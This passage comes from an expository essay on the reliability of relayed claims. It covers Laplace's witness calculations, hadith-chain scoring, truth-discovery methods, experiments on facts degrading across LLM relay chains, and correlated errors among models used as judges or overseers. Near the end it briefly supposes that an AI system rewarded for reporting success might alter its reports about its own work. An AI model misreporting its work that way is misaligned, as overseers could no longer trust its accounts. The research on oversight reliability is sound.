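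If ticket 73 came out, both witnesses name it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If another ticket came out, both must be wrong, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and their separate mistakes must also land on 73. Laplace showed that for two independent witnesses with reliabilities p and q, the chance that they are right is:

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(n − 1))

For these two witnesses, the probability that their shared answer is correct is 0.69 if there are two possible answers, 0.95 if there are ten and 0.996 if there are a hundred. Mediocre witnesses become convincing when they agree on one of many possible answers, because they would be unlikely to choose the same wrong one.

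Laplace noted that the result is much weaker if the witnesses could have heard each other. If they always choose the same wrong ticket when both are wrong, the chance that they are right falls back to 0.69, however many tickets there are. Models can make the same mistakes without any contact. If two models tend to blame worn seals for every pump failure, their agreement on that cause is weak evidence. Their agreement on the figure of 14 would be strong evidence if they had read the log separately.

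A shared odd detail can also be a sign of copying, so an overseer has to find out whether information could have passed between the chains before counting the detail in the claim's favour.

### Why the prior matters

Bayes' rule also accounts for a claim's prior probability, which is how probable the claim was before anyone reported it. In another of Laplace's examples, an urn holds one white ball and many black ones. Suppose there are 999 black balls, and a witness who is right 99% of the time reports that the white one was drawn. In a thousand draws, the white ball would come out about once, but the witness would mistake a black ball for the white one about ten times. His report therefore has only about a 9% chance of being true.

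Suppose the same witness reports that ticket 73 was drawn from an urn of a thousand tickets. This event was just as improbable as the white ball, yet his report is 99% likely to be true. The difference is that a mistake about the ticket could have produced any of 999 wrong numbers, whereas every mistake about a black ball produces a report of the white one. The philosopher Lydia McGrew, in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, distinguishes claims that are improbable merely because they are specific from claims that are "improbable by type". The claim that a neighbour was walking a collie called Daisy is merely specific, but the claim that the neighbour was walking an elephant is improbable by type and gives listeners reason to doubt the witness.

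A report that the pump failed 14 times is specific in this sense. A report that it failed 1,400 times is improbable by type, because such a figure probably results more often from an extraction tool adding zeros than from a pump failing that many times. The report is still some evidence. In the white ball example, the witness's report raised the probability of a white ball from 0.1% to 9%, which is far too low to accept the claim but may be high enough to justify checking the source.

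McGrew also considers a witness who has a reason to favour one answer. A woman announces the winner of a lottery with 100 tickets, and her brother, who owns ticket 1, has threatened to harm her if he loses. With the error rates McGrew assumes, her announcement that ticket 1 has won raises the probability that it did from 1% to only about 8%. If she names ticket 2 instead, the probability that it won rises from 1% to 83%. By the same reasoning, Adi ibn Thabit's hadith in praise of Ali deserved more suspicion than his other reports because he was a Shiite, even if he was equally honest in all of them. Similarly, a model's report of worn seals is weaker evidence if the model tends to mention them regardless of what is in the log.

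### Estimating reliability from agreement

All these calculations require knowing how reliable the sources are, and an overseer often has no answer key to measure that with. Laplace showed how to estimate the reliability of judges without knowing the correct verdict in any case. Suppose three judges decide independently, each with the same chance p of being right. They are unanimous when all are right or all are wrong, which happens with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. If half of the court's judgments are unanimous, p must be 0.789, and a unanimous judgment is then right 98% of the time.

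Laplace made two assumptions. The first was that a judge is right more often than wrong, which he considered natural to expect. He needed it to rule out the equation's second solution, 0.211, which exists because judges who are usually wrong agree as often as judges who are usually right. The second was that the judges did not influence each other. If two of them copied the third, every judgment would be unanimous and all three would appear infallible.

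Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently. It gives each observer a table showing how often they report each answer for each possible true answer, which is more informative than a single accuracy figure. Suppose a model reports 95% of real pump failures but also reports a failure in 30% of cases where there was none. If half of the cases are real failures, its "yes" is right 76% of the time and its "no" 93% of the time. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, usually from a vote, and fills in the tables as if the guess were correct. It then uses the tables and Bayes' rule to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the guess stops changing.

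Computer scientists call a related family of methods truth discovery. The principle, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, put it, is that sources which often provide true information are reliable, and information from reliable sources is probably true. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, illustrate this with the employers of five database researchers, as listed by sources that here have the names A, B and C:

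| Researcher | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT |
| DeWitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW |

A simplified version of their method goes as follows:

1. Take a vote. It settles everyone except Carey, for whom there are three different answers.
2. Score the sources on the four settled answers. A has four right, B three and C two. To avoid treating anyone as perfect on so little evidence, add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to each score. The estimated accuracies are 5/6, 4/6 and 3/6.
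3. Weigh the answers for Carey. If there are five possible wrong answers, a source with accuracy a multiplies the odds of its answer by 5a/(1 − a), which is 25 for A, 10 for B and 5 for C. UCI now has a probability of 0.58.
4. Score the sources again with UCI as Carey's employer, and weigh the answers again. The probability of UCI rises to 0.69, and no answer changes after that.

UCI is correct, and A is the only source that is right about everyone. The imaginary answers in step 2 guard against probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes software for Dawid and Skene's model, warns that the classical way of fitting the model often yields such probabilities.

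The method can distinguish sources only by differences that appear in the data. Li and colleagues use a table in which three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians. Their ideal result matches the second source on all six, including Barack Obama, whose birthplace it gives as Hawaii while the other two sources give Kenya. But the second and third sources agree with each other on three politicians, the first agrees with each of them on one more, and all three differ on the last, so nothing in the table makes the second source look better than the third. A reader prefers the second because they already know where Obama was born. The survey reports that even a small set of known answers improves the results, so an overseer who can open a few of the original documents should do that first.

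### What copying does to the estimates

Dong and colleagues then add two more sources that copy from C: D, which copies everything, and E, which makes one mistake of its own. C's wrong answers for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy now win the vote. Scored against these results, C and D appear to have all five answers right and E four, while A, the only source that really has all five right, appears to have two. After one more round of weighing, the method gives Carey's wrong employer a probability of more than 99.9%. Copying among students could distort narrators' grades in the same way.

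Shared mistakes can reveal copying. Suppose two sources are each right 60% of the time and there are five equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they both give the right answer with probability 0.36 and make the same mistake with probability 0.032. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, these probabilities rise to 0.55 and 0.33. A shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only about 1.5, while a shared mistake multiplies them by about 10.

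Using this requires knowing which answers are mistakes, which is what the method is meant to determine. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate copying, accuracy and the true answers together, and they look for copying from the first round. Otherwise, a source with many copies would win the early votes, and its mistakes would look like shared truths.

They tested the method on 877 online bookstores' author lists for 1,263 computer science books, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. A simple vote got 71% of the author lists right. Accounting for the stores' accuracy raised this to 79%, accounting for copying raised it to 83%, and accounting for both raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right 58% of the time, so being copied was evidently not a sign of quality.

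Li and colleagues note that looking for shared mistakes doesn't detect copying from a good source, because there are few mistakes to share. The copied answers are mostly right, but an overseer will overestimate how much independent support they have.

Models that learned from similar text can also make the same mistakes without copying each other's answers. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that this can make any method that assumes independence fail, even if it is given each model's exact accuracy. In one of their constructions, every model is more accurate than a coin toss, but when the right answer is yes, the models all lean the same way, usually towards yes but sometimes towards no. When they lean towards no, the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence, and adding more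 models does not reduce the error. The construction is artificial, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a milder form of the problem in practice, using nine models whose errors were strongly correlated. On one dataset, combining their verdicts with Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% right, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. On another, the method did slightly better than the vote.

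### HadithRank

*Mathematical Hadith Verification With Information Theory* (Hawramani, 2019) applies Hooper's two rules to hadiths, without mentioning Hooper. Its algorithm, HadithRank, gives every trustworthy transmitter a reliability of 0.6. It multiplies reliabilities along a chain, which Hawramani confusingly calls the "weakest link" principle, and combines parallel chains by multiplying their chances of failure. A hadith in al-Bukhari's collection that condemns musical instruments has a single chain of six transmitters, so it scores 0.6^6, or 4.7%. Another, in which the Prophet lets two girls sing in his house, has many branches and scores 21.7%. Hawramani concludes that the hadith in favour of music is 4.6 times stronger.

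HadithRank handles some shared links correctly. The second hadith reaches the collectors only through Aisha and her nephew Urwa, so its score cannot exceed 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, however many people transmitted it from Urwa. This limit follows the same reasoning as the shared-source calculation and improves on counting chains.

The main problem is the figure of 0.6, which Hawramani chose rather than measured. He tried different values until the scores were well spread out and matched his sense of which hadiths were stronger, and he writes that the choice is "entirely about utility and convention". Yet he also claims that a score of 50% means the laws of physics rule out any greater confidence based on the isnad. The score cannot establish a physical limit, because it depends on a value he chose for convenience.

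His comparison of the two hadiths depends heavily on this choice. With a reliability of 0.9 per transmitter, the hadith against music would score 53% and the other at most 81%, about one and a half times as much. The choice can even change which of two hadiths scores higher. A hadith with two separate chains of three transmitters scores higher than one with a single chain of two if the reliability is 0.6 (38.5% against 36%), but lower if it is 0.5 (23.4% against 25%).

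HadithRank also treats all parallel branches as independent. In Cook's example of the invented saying, it would count Ahmad, Bakr and Dawud as three separate witnesses to the teacher, with a combined reliability of 94%. The program also misses some shared links that are visible in the chains, because it recognises a repeated name only where the chain before it is the same. If one man transmits a report from two different teachers, the program counts him as two people and gives the report a reliability of 59%. The correct figure under its own rules is 50%.

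Hawramani lowers the score for transmitters with a doubtful reputation, often to 0.3, but the program ignores any value above 0.6. Al-Zuhri therefore counts for no more than any other trustworthy transmitter. Hawramani thus deliberately discards much of what the critics learned by comparing students' reports, because he thinks information about transmitters is itself open to corruption.

An overseer can replace 0.6 with measured values for the tools and models in an AI system, which nobody can do for a hadith. The same multiplication would then rest on evidence, provided the overseer also measured how often the models make the same mistakes.

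## Experiments on passing claims from model to model

Several research groups have measured how much of a text survives when language models pass it along a chain, in some cases for a hundred relays. The results range from almost no loss to almost complete loss. Much of the difference comes from the researchers' instructions to the models, and much of the rest from how capable the models were.

### The transmission chain

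The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the basic design in 1932. One person reads a text and retells it, the next retells that version, and so on, as in the children's game of telephone. Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran chains of this kind with a language model in 2023. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) developed the design into a general way of testing models. They gave a model one of 20 human-written texts and told it to rephrase the text, continue it or take inspiration from it. They then gave the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and continued the chain for 50 relays.

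At each relay they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was. For each property, they then fitted a straight line to the values at the two ends of the chains:

final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s is 0, every chain ends at the same value wherever it began. If s is between 0 and 1, the chains move part of the way towards a common value, I/(1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. For example, if I is 200 characters and s is 0.5, the attractor is 400 characters. A text of 100 characters then ends at 250, one of 1,000 ends at 700, and only a text of 400 keeps its length. Laplace's chain of witnesses also has an attractor, because the chance that the witnesses report the right ticket moves towards 1/n.

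Loose instructions produced stronger attractors than tight instructions did. After many relays, the texts often differed from what a single relay produced, so testing only one relay can miss changes that appear later in the chain. But these results concern style, such as length and tone, and a report could keep both while every figure in it changed.

### Repeated translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured the loss of factual accuracy over repeated translation. In each round, a model translated an English document into another language and back, and each chain ran for 100 rounds. The documents were 100 to 200 words long and came from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news stories. After each round, a second model split the English text into single statements and checked each one against the original. The score is the share of statements that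 the original supports. It does not count omissions, so a text that lost half of its facts but kept the rest intact would still score 100%.

One news story began with a lorry driver who had to pay a fine after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. The chain went through Thai. By the tenth round, a bus had received a fine of $50,000, and by the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock. The number stayed the same in every relay, but it changed from the car's value to a fine and then to compensation. An overseer who only checked whether the number appeared in the source would have passed both later versions.

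Translation through French, German and Dutch did the least damage, and translation through Thai did the most. On the news stories, Llama, the better of the two main models, lost accuracy about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French, and Mistral, the other, lost it more than five times as fast. Mohamed and colleagues report these rates as average gradients between 0.004 and 0.040. The gradients are useful for ranking the chains, but they can't be average losses per round over the whole chain, because a score that starts at 1 can't fall by 0.04 a hundred times.

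In the hardest set-up, each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German, with one of the two models chosen at random for each translation. After ten rounds, or 50 relays, the original supported only 5.4% of the statements. By Hooper's multiplication rule, 50 relays that each kept 94% of the facts would have about the same effect.

When a chain through Thai used both Llama and Mistral, accuracy fell almost as fast as with Mistral alone and about twice as fast as with Llama alone. This roughly fits the weakest-link rule, although the margins of error are wide enough to allow other explanations.

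Mohamed and colleagues found two ways to slow the loss. The first was to lower the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. With the temperature close to zero, a chain through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then held steady, probably because a model with almost no randomness will keep producing the same passage once that passage translates back into itself. At a temperature of 1, the losses continued throughout. The second way was to give the model detailed instructions to preserve the whole meaning, which kept more of the facts than simply asking for a translation.

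The researchers tried each remedy on only 30 news stories and used models with seven to nine billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The same models also lost facts even without translation, when they rephrased English text in English despite instructions to keep the full meaning.

### Twelve facts and six relays

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave models the simpler job of passing everything on. A program wrote short briefs about software migrations, technical incidents and deliveries. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as who owned a task, how many days remained and which step had to come first. Because the facts were invented, a model could not fill a gap with knowledge from its training. The first model rewrote the brief in a set format. Each later model saw only the previous message and had to reissue all of it in the same format, for six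 relays in total.

Zeng measured survival in two ways. A capable model read each message and answered twelve questions about it, and a program compared the answers with the true facts. The program also searched each message for the exact wording of every fact.

After DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong model, had relayed the briefs six times, the question-answering model could still answer at least 97.3% of the questions correctly from the messages in every format. Most of the small loss came at the first relay, when DeepSeek-v4-flash converted the brief into the new format. The true loss may be even smaller, because Zeng did not test how well the question-answering model read the original briefs.

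Zeng then repeated the experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. The share of right answers after six relays fell to between 61% and 82%, depending on the format. The table gives the small model's results by exact wording, a measure that does not require another model to read the text.

| Format | What the model had to write | Facts left after one relay | Facts left after six relays |
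|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Ordinary prose, with no further rules | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| Careful prose | Prose that conveys every fact and copies numbers, names and codes exactly | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| JSON | A structured record with six fixed headings, such as "people" and "constraints" | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Triples | One line per fact, split into subject, relation and object | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Key-value | One line per fact, under a label that the model chose | 72.5% | 59.3% |

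The small model lost many facts when it first put a brief into JSON, but few after that. Zeng suggests that the fixed headings gave every fact a set place at each relay. Careful prose lost the fewest facts at first but more later, and it had still kept slightly more than JSON after six relays. If the trends continued, JSON would overtake it around the ninth or tenth relay, but Zeng did not run chains that long. For the strong model, careful prose was as accurate as JSON and about a quarter shorter.

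An overseer who tested the small model on one relay and applied the multiplication rule would have greatly overestimated the loss of facts. For JSON, the rule predicts that 0.842^6, or 36%, of the facts would survive six relays, but 80% did. It also predicts too much loss for the other four formats. One reason is that the first relay included a conversion that the later ones did not repeat. Another may be that some facts are harder to pass on than others, so those disappear early and the rest are fairly safe. After the first relay, the small model kept about 99% of the remaining facts per relay in JSON and about 96% in free prose. The formulas for relayed testimony use rates like these, but the overseer has to measure the first relay separately.

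In three of the formats, the small model scored three to five points lower on the questions than on exact wording. It kept names and numbers but lost what they referred to, as with the £50,000. For example, a message might name both the owner and the reviewer but swap their roles.

Real agents usually have other work to do as they pass information on, so Zeng also asked the strong model to identify the most urgent item at each relay before reissuing the brief. Its messages grew by 24% to 53%, but the share of right answers changed by less than two percentage points. The program removed this analysis before the next relay, so the test shows that the extra work did not distract the model. It did not cover what happens when a model's comments are passed on with the facts.

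### A false name survives

Zeng also inserted an error on purpose. After the third relay, a program replaced a task owner's name with a plausible name that appeared nowhere in the brief, in one case changing Felix Okafor to Hassan Petrov. The small model then relayed both the altered and the unaltered message three more times. The program could make the change in 164 of 200 chains, because the true name had already disappeared from the others.

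The false name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. In the unaltered chains, the true name survived in 86% to 100%. The model passed on true and false names about equally well, and the formats that best preserved the facts also best preserved the error. Key-value lines, the least faithful format, lost the false name most often.

No model could have corrected this error from the message alone, because nothing else in the brief showed who the owner was. Zeng acknowledges this, so the title's "not corrective" applies only to errors of that kind. If an altered message had given a total of 14 failures above a list of 12 dates, a model might have noticed the mismatch, but it might not have corrected the right number.

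The false name did no detectable harm to the other eleven facts, but the experiment was too small to rule out moderate harm. In free prose, the harm could have been as high as 13 percentage points. Zeng also chose a fact that no other fact depended on, whereas a wrong deadline, for example, could lead a model to change the schedule built around it.

If a claim stays the same from the fourth relay to the last, an overseer still can't conclude that it was right at the fourth. Checking has to start before the error entered the chain, usually at the source.

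### Why one pipeline collapsed

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) report a much worse result in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They used 200 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, each with four options. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% of them correctly alone. Accuracy was 41.2% with two copies of the model in a chain, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, slightly worse than guessing. Most of the drop had already occurred with two copies. These figures come from separate set-ups, so they do not show a single pipeline getting steadily worse.

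Zeng argues that chains collapse only when their stages transform the content or when the models are weak. GPT-4.1 mini could answer the questions, so if Zeng is right, the failure must have come from what the stages had to do. The prompts support this explanation. In the three-agent set-up, the first agent saw the question and had to write two or three paragraphs about its meaning and the relevant fields of knowledge, without answering it. The second agent saw only this analysis and reasoned about the options. The third saw only the second's text and chose a letter.

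Nobody told the first agent to repeat the question or the four options. If it left them out, a later agent could work out the right answer and still not know whether it was A, B, C or D. The score therefore depends partly on whether the analysis happened to include the options, so the fall from 90.7% to 22.5% is not a measure of the normal loss over five relays.

Ao and colleagues also tried a version in which the first agent estimated the probability of each option and the later agents passed on the four numbers. On 50 of the questions, three agents using numbers reached 75.2%, compared with 58.1% for three agents using prose. Ao and colleagues attribute the difference to the message format. But the first agent also gave an answer by sending probabilities, whereas the first agent writing prose was told not to give one, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect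 of allowing an answer.

Zeng's explanation fits the results, but they come from studies with different models, tasks and measures. A cleaner test would keep the five agents and tell each one to copy the question and options exactly before adding its analysis. If Zeng is right, accuracy should return to about 90%. "Transforming" is also a loose term, since the strong model in his own experiment transformed prose into JSON and lost almost nothing. The pipeline's fault was that its agents were not told to pass on what later agents would need.

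Ao and colleagues also prove a general limit. If no new information enters a chain, its final decision can be no better on average than that of an ideal decision-maker who sees everything the chain started with. They work out the cost of each relay for a forecaster who has to give probabilities and pays a logarithmic penalty for being wrong. Let Y be the right answer, M₀ the original material and M₁ to M_L the successive messages. The total cost of relaying is then:

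I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_{L−1} | M_L)

Each term is the information about the answer that the earlier message would add for someone who already had the later one. It is never negative, and it is zero if the later message kept everything relevant. What is relevant depends on the decision. Dropping the note about tests loses nothing relevant if the overseer only wants to know how many times the pump failed, but it may lose a great deal if the overseer has to decide whether to replace the pump.

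A chain that copies its input perfectly loses nothing, so the theorem does not imply a collapse. Extra agents may still help, because the theorem compares the chain with an ideal reader, whereas a real model can miss something that a second reading would catch.

### When a tool adds information

The limit no longer holds when a stage obtains new information, for example from a search. Ao and colleagues tested this with single agents that could use a tool. Access to Wikipedia did not help with the academic questions, where accuracy was 87.2% with it and 90.7% without it. They then wrote questions about 200 invented entities, whose details the model could find only by looking them up. The model got 24.3% of these right without the tool, about what guessing would give, and 82.7% with it.

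The model still failed on about one question in six, although the answers were available. The prompt allowed but did not require the model to use the tool, so in some of these failures it may never have looked. In others, it may have looked and misread the result. An overseer would want to distinguish the two kinds of failure, because a record of tool calls would reveal only the first.

In another set-up, two agents searched and a third combined their reports. Accuracy was 89.8% whether the two agents used different sources or both used Wikipedia. The model could answer most of these questions unaided, so the test is a poor measure of the value of a second source. These experiments also stop soon after the search and do not follow a retrieved fact through several further models, as happens to the figure in the pump example. Zeng cites a mathematical analysis of how errors build up over successive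 tool calls, but an overseer still needs measured error rates to use such an analysis.

### Passing on the important parts

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) told each model in a chain to pass the next model "the important parts" of what it had received. They used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and ran 100 chains of 100 relays for each text. They tracked 26 details in one text, an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries.

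On average, about nine details survived, and the story shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 relays. The name of the city survived in every chain and the vote count in 30% of them. Percentages, quotations and qualifications disappeared fastest. Half of the hedged statements, such as a councilman's warning that the budget was likely to increase, were gone after one relay. This early loss matters more to most overseers than the result after 100 relays, since few real chains are that long. The note that two of the pump's failures happened during tests is the kind of detail that a model would drop early.

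Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from extremely tentative to absurdly certain, and scored them for assertiveness on a scale from 0 to 10. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended close to 4.4, so the tentative ones became more confident and the confident ones less so. This convergence is an attractor of the kind that Perez and colleagues had looked for. An overseer who receives a moderately confident sentence at the end of a long chain can therefore infer very little about how confident the source was.

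At the end of each chain, the researchers asked the model to present the information to a human reader. For the news story, this step restored nothing that the relays had lost. For posts that expressed anxiety or anger, it did more damage than all the relays before it, which a test of the relays alone would have missed. After 100 relays, 96% of the chains that started with an anxious post about a new job still produced an anxious text. After the rewrite for a human reader, only 27% did, and most of the texts had become hopeful.

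These losses came from a capable model, but they don't contradict Zeng's results, because Zeng told the models to pass on everything, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara told them to choose what to pass on. A model that drops a percentage because it seems unimportant has followed its instructions, even though the reader may have needed it. Telling a summarising model which details it must keep may therefore be more useful than replacing it with a stronger one.

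### What readers notice

Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked people to read either an original text or one that had gone through the whole chain, with about 200 participants for each kind. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Almost everyone who read the relayed version still knew the level of public support, but only 1% could name the councilman who had objected.

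Relayed text could also seem more trustworthy. Readers rated the credibility of a tentative passage about sweeteners at 3.78 out of 7 in the original and 4.42 after relaying. For a very assertive passage, the rating rose from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers also found the relayed versions more convincing and their level of confidence more appropriate.

The fall in knowledge comes from the library story and the rise in credibility from the sweetener passages, so these results don't show that relaying makes the same text both less informative and more believable. The researchers had also written the sweetener passages to sound unusually hesitant or unusually confident, so almost any move towards ordinary prose might have made them more credible, and relaying might not do the same for a well-written original.

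The readers did notice some problems. They rated the relayed library story as less sufficient than the original (2.86 versus 3.49 out of 7), and they rated a relayed text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker as less fair to both sides (4.46 versus 6.46). People can apparently sense that a text is thin or one-sided, but they can't tell from the text which facts are missing, and a smooth tone may make them less inclined to find out.

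### Conditions outside the experiments

These chains passed along short texts, mostly no longer than a few hundred words. An agent that works for several hours may read hundreds of pages, write notes for itself and hand over a summary of those notes. It has to decide what matters before anyone knows what the overseer will ask. Zeng's twelve facts were all important by design, so a model could succeed by keeping everything, but a model that must reduce 300 pages to one can't do that.

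Most of the chains also passed a single text from one model to the next, whereas in the pump example the second model merges the log with a bulletin and an inspection report. If the log gives 14 failures and the bulletin suggests a lower number, the model has to report both, choose one or blend them. None of these five studies measured which it would do. The closest evidence comes from Ghafouri and Ferrara, who relayed texts containing four arguments about a public issue. Persuasive arguments kept about 25% of their key phrases after 100 relays, and less persuasive ones kept 14%. When each argument was relayed alone, the gap was small or absent. Competition for space therefore seems to harm the less persuasive side of a disagreement, but this finding may not apply to conflicting figures, because being persuasive is different from being accurate.

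Finally, the models had nothing to gain by misreporting, unlike the forgers whom hadith critics worried about. An AI system might alter a claim if its training had rewarded it for reporting that a task had succeeded. Its error rate on neutral briefs would then be weak evidence of how accurately it reports on its own work. Al-Shadhakuni had the best memory of his time but changed hadiths to suit the occasion, and he would have done very well in Zeng's experiment because it gave him no reason to change anything.

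## Experiments on whether agreement between models counts as corroboration

Suppose the overseer of the pump report gives the log to a second model, which also finds 14 failures. How much the overseer learns depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to measure this by asking many models the same questions. They found that models share far more errors than chance would produce, and that more accurate models tend to share more errors.

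### Wrong in the same way

Two accurate models usually agree because both are right, so counting their agreements reveals little about their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They took the answers from two public leaderboards, Helm and Hugging Face. Helm's questions have four options, so two models picking wrong options at random would match a third of the time.

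| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Matching wrong answers expected by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Matching wrong answers observed | 60% | 42% |
| Effect of sharing a developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Effect of sharing a base architecture | no data | +7.6 points |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

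Some pairs of models made the same errors for no obvious reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Agreement on wrong answers can easily exceed chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on questions about Colombian law, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A shared mistake misleads an overseer equally whether it comes from shared training or from a tempting option. In the same test, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right. The best single model got 90.5%, but an overseer would have needed an answer key to identify it.

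Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested the link with capability more directly. Their measure compares the agreement they observed with the agreement they would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The similarity score is 0 for independent models and higher for models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose steadily with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and the researchers did not determine its cause.

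### How many witnesses a panel is worth

Statisticians can convert correlated errors into an effective number of witnesses. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten models with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because this number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains that correlation multiplies the variance of the average result of n models by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Dividing n by that factor therefore gives the number of independent models whose average would have the same variance.

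Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to models that had to pick the better of two answers. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) applied it to models' calls on stocks.

| Panel | Size | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
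| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on stocks (*Unanimously Bullish*) | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as four to six independent ones. The comparison between models and humans favours the humans, because the annotators' own majority answer served as the answer key. If most of them had shared a mistake, the test would have scored it as correct.

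The effective number does not directly tell an overseer how far to trust two models that agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps. If two models each have an error rate of e, both are wrong with probability:

e² + ρe(1 − e)

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had error rates of about 8%. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, two such models are both wrong 4.8% of the time and both right 88.8% of the time. An answer they agree on is therefore right 95% of the time, compared with 92% for one model alone and 99% for agreement between two independent models. The second model is still somewhat useful for flagging errors, since it would disagree with about 40% of the first model's errors.

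An overseer has to calculate ρ from the models' errors, not their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models sorting software packages were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, a figure based on how strongly their "yes" votes clustered on the same packages. By this calculation, five perfect models would count as one, because they would all vote yes on the same packages.

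### Choosing a second model

Using a model from another company to get an independent opinion helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

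Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open models by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the share rose slightly. This is because much of the overlap comes from the formula's e² term, which depends only on how often each model is wrong. Choosing a more accurate second model can therefore reduce shared errors more than choosing one from a different family.

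Adding weak models to a panel of strong ones makes the panel's errors more independent, but the weak models' own mistakes can outweigh that benefit. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%.

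Gorbett and colleagues also devised a test for shared errors that needs no answer key. An overseer could ask two models separately whether the pump failed more than ten times, and then whether it failed ten times or fewer. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error, because the two claims can't both be true. In the experiments, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this test alone could establish that at least 11% were. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. Models that rarely contradict themselves can therefore share many errors and still pass.

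### Several readers of one document

Several models reading the same document can't corroborate it, even if their errors are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a model, which reported on invented documents containing evidence about an unknown quantity. A program then combined the reports into a range meant to contain the true value. The range contained it 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document, because the program treated each report as new evidence and made the range too narrow. The problem disappeared when Bara kept the number of reports fixed but drew them from as many as 16 separate documents.

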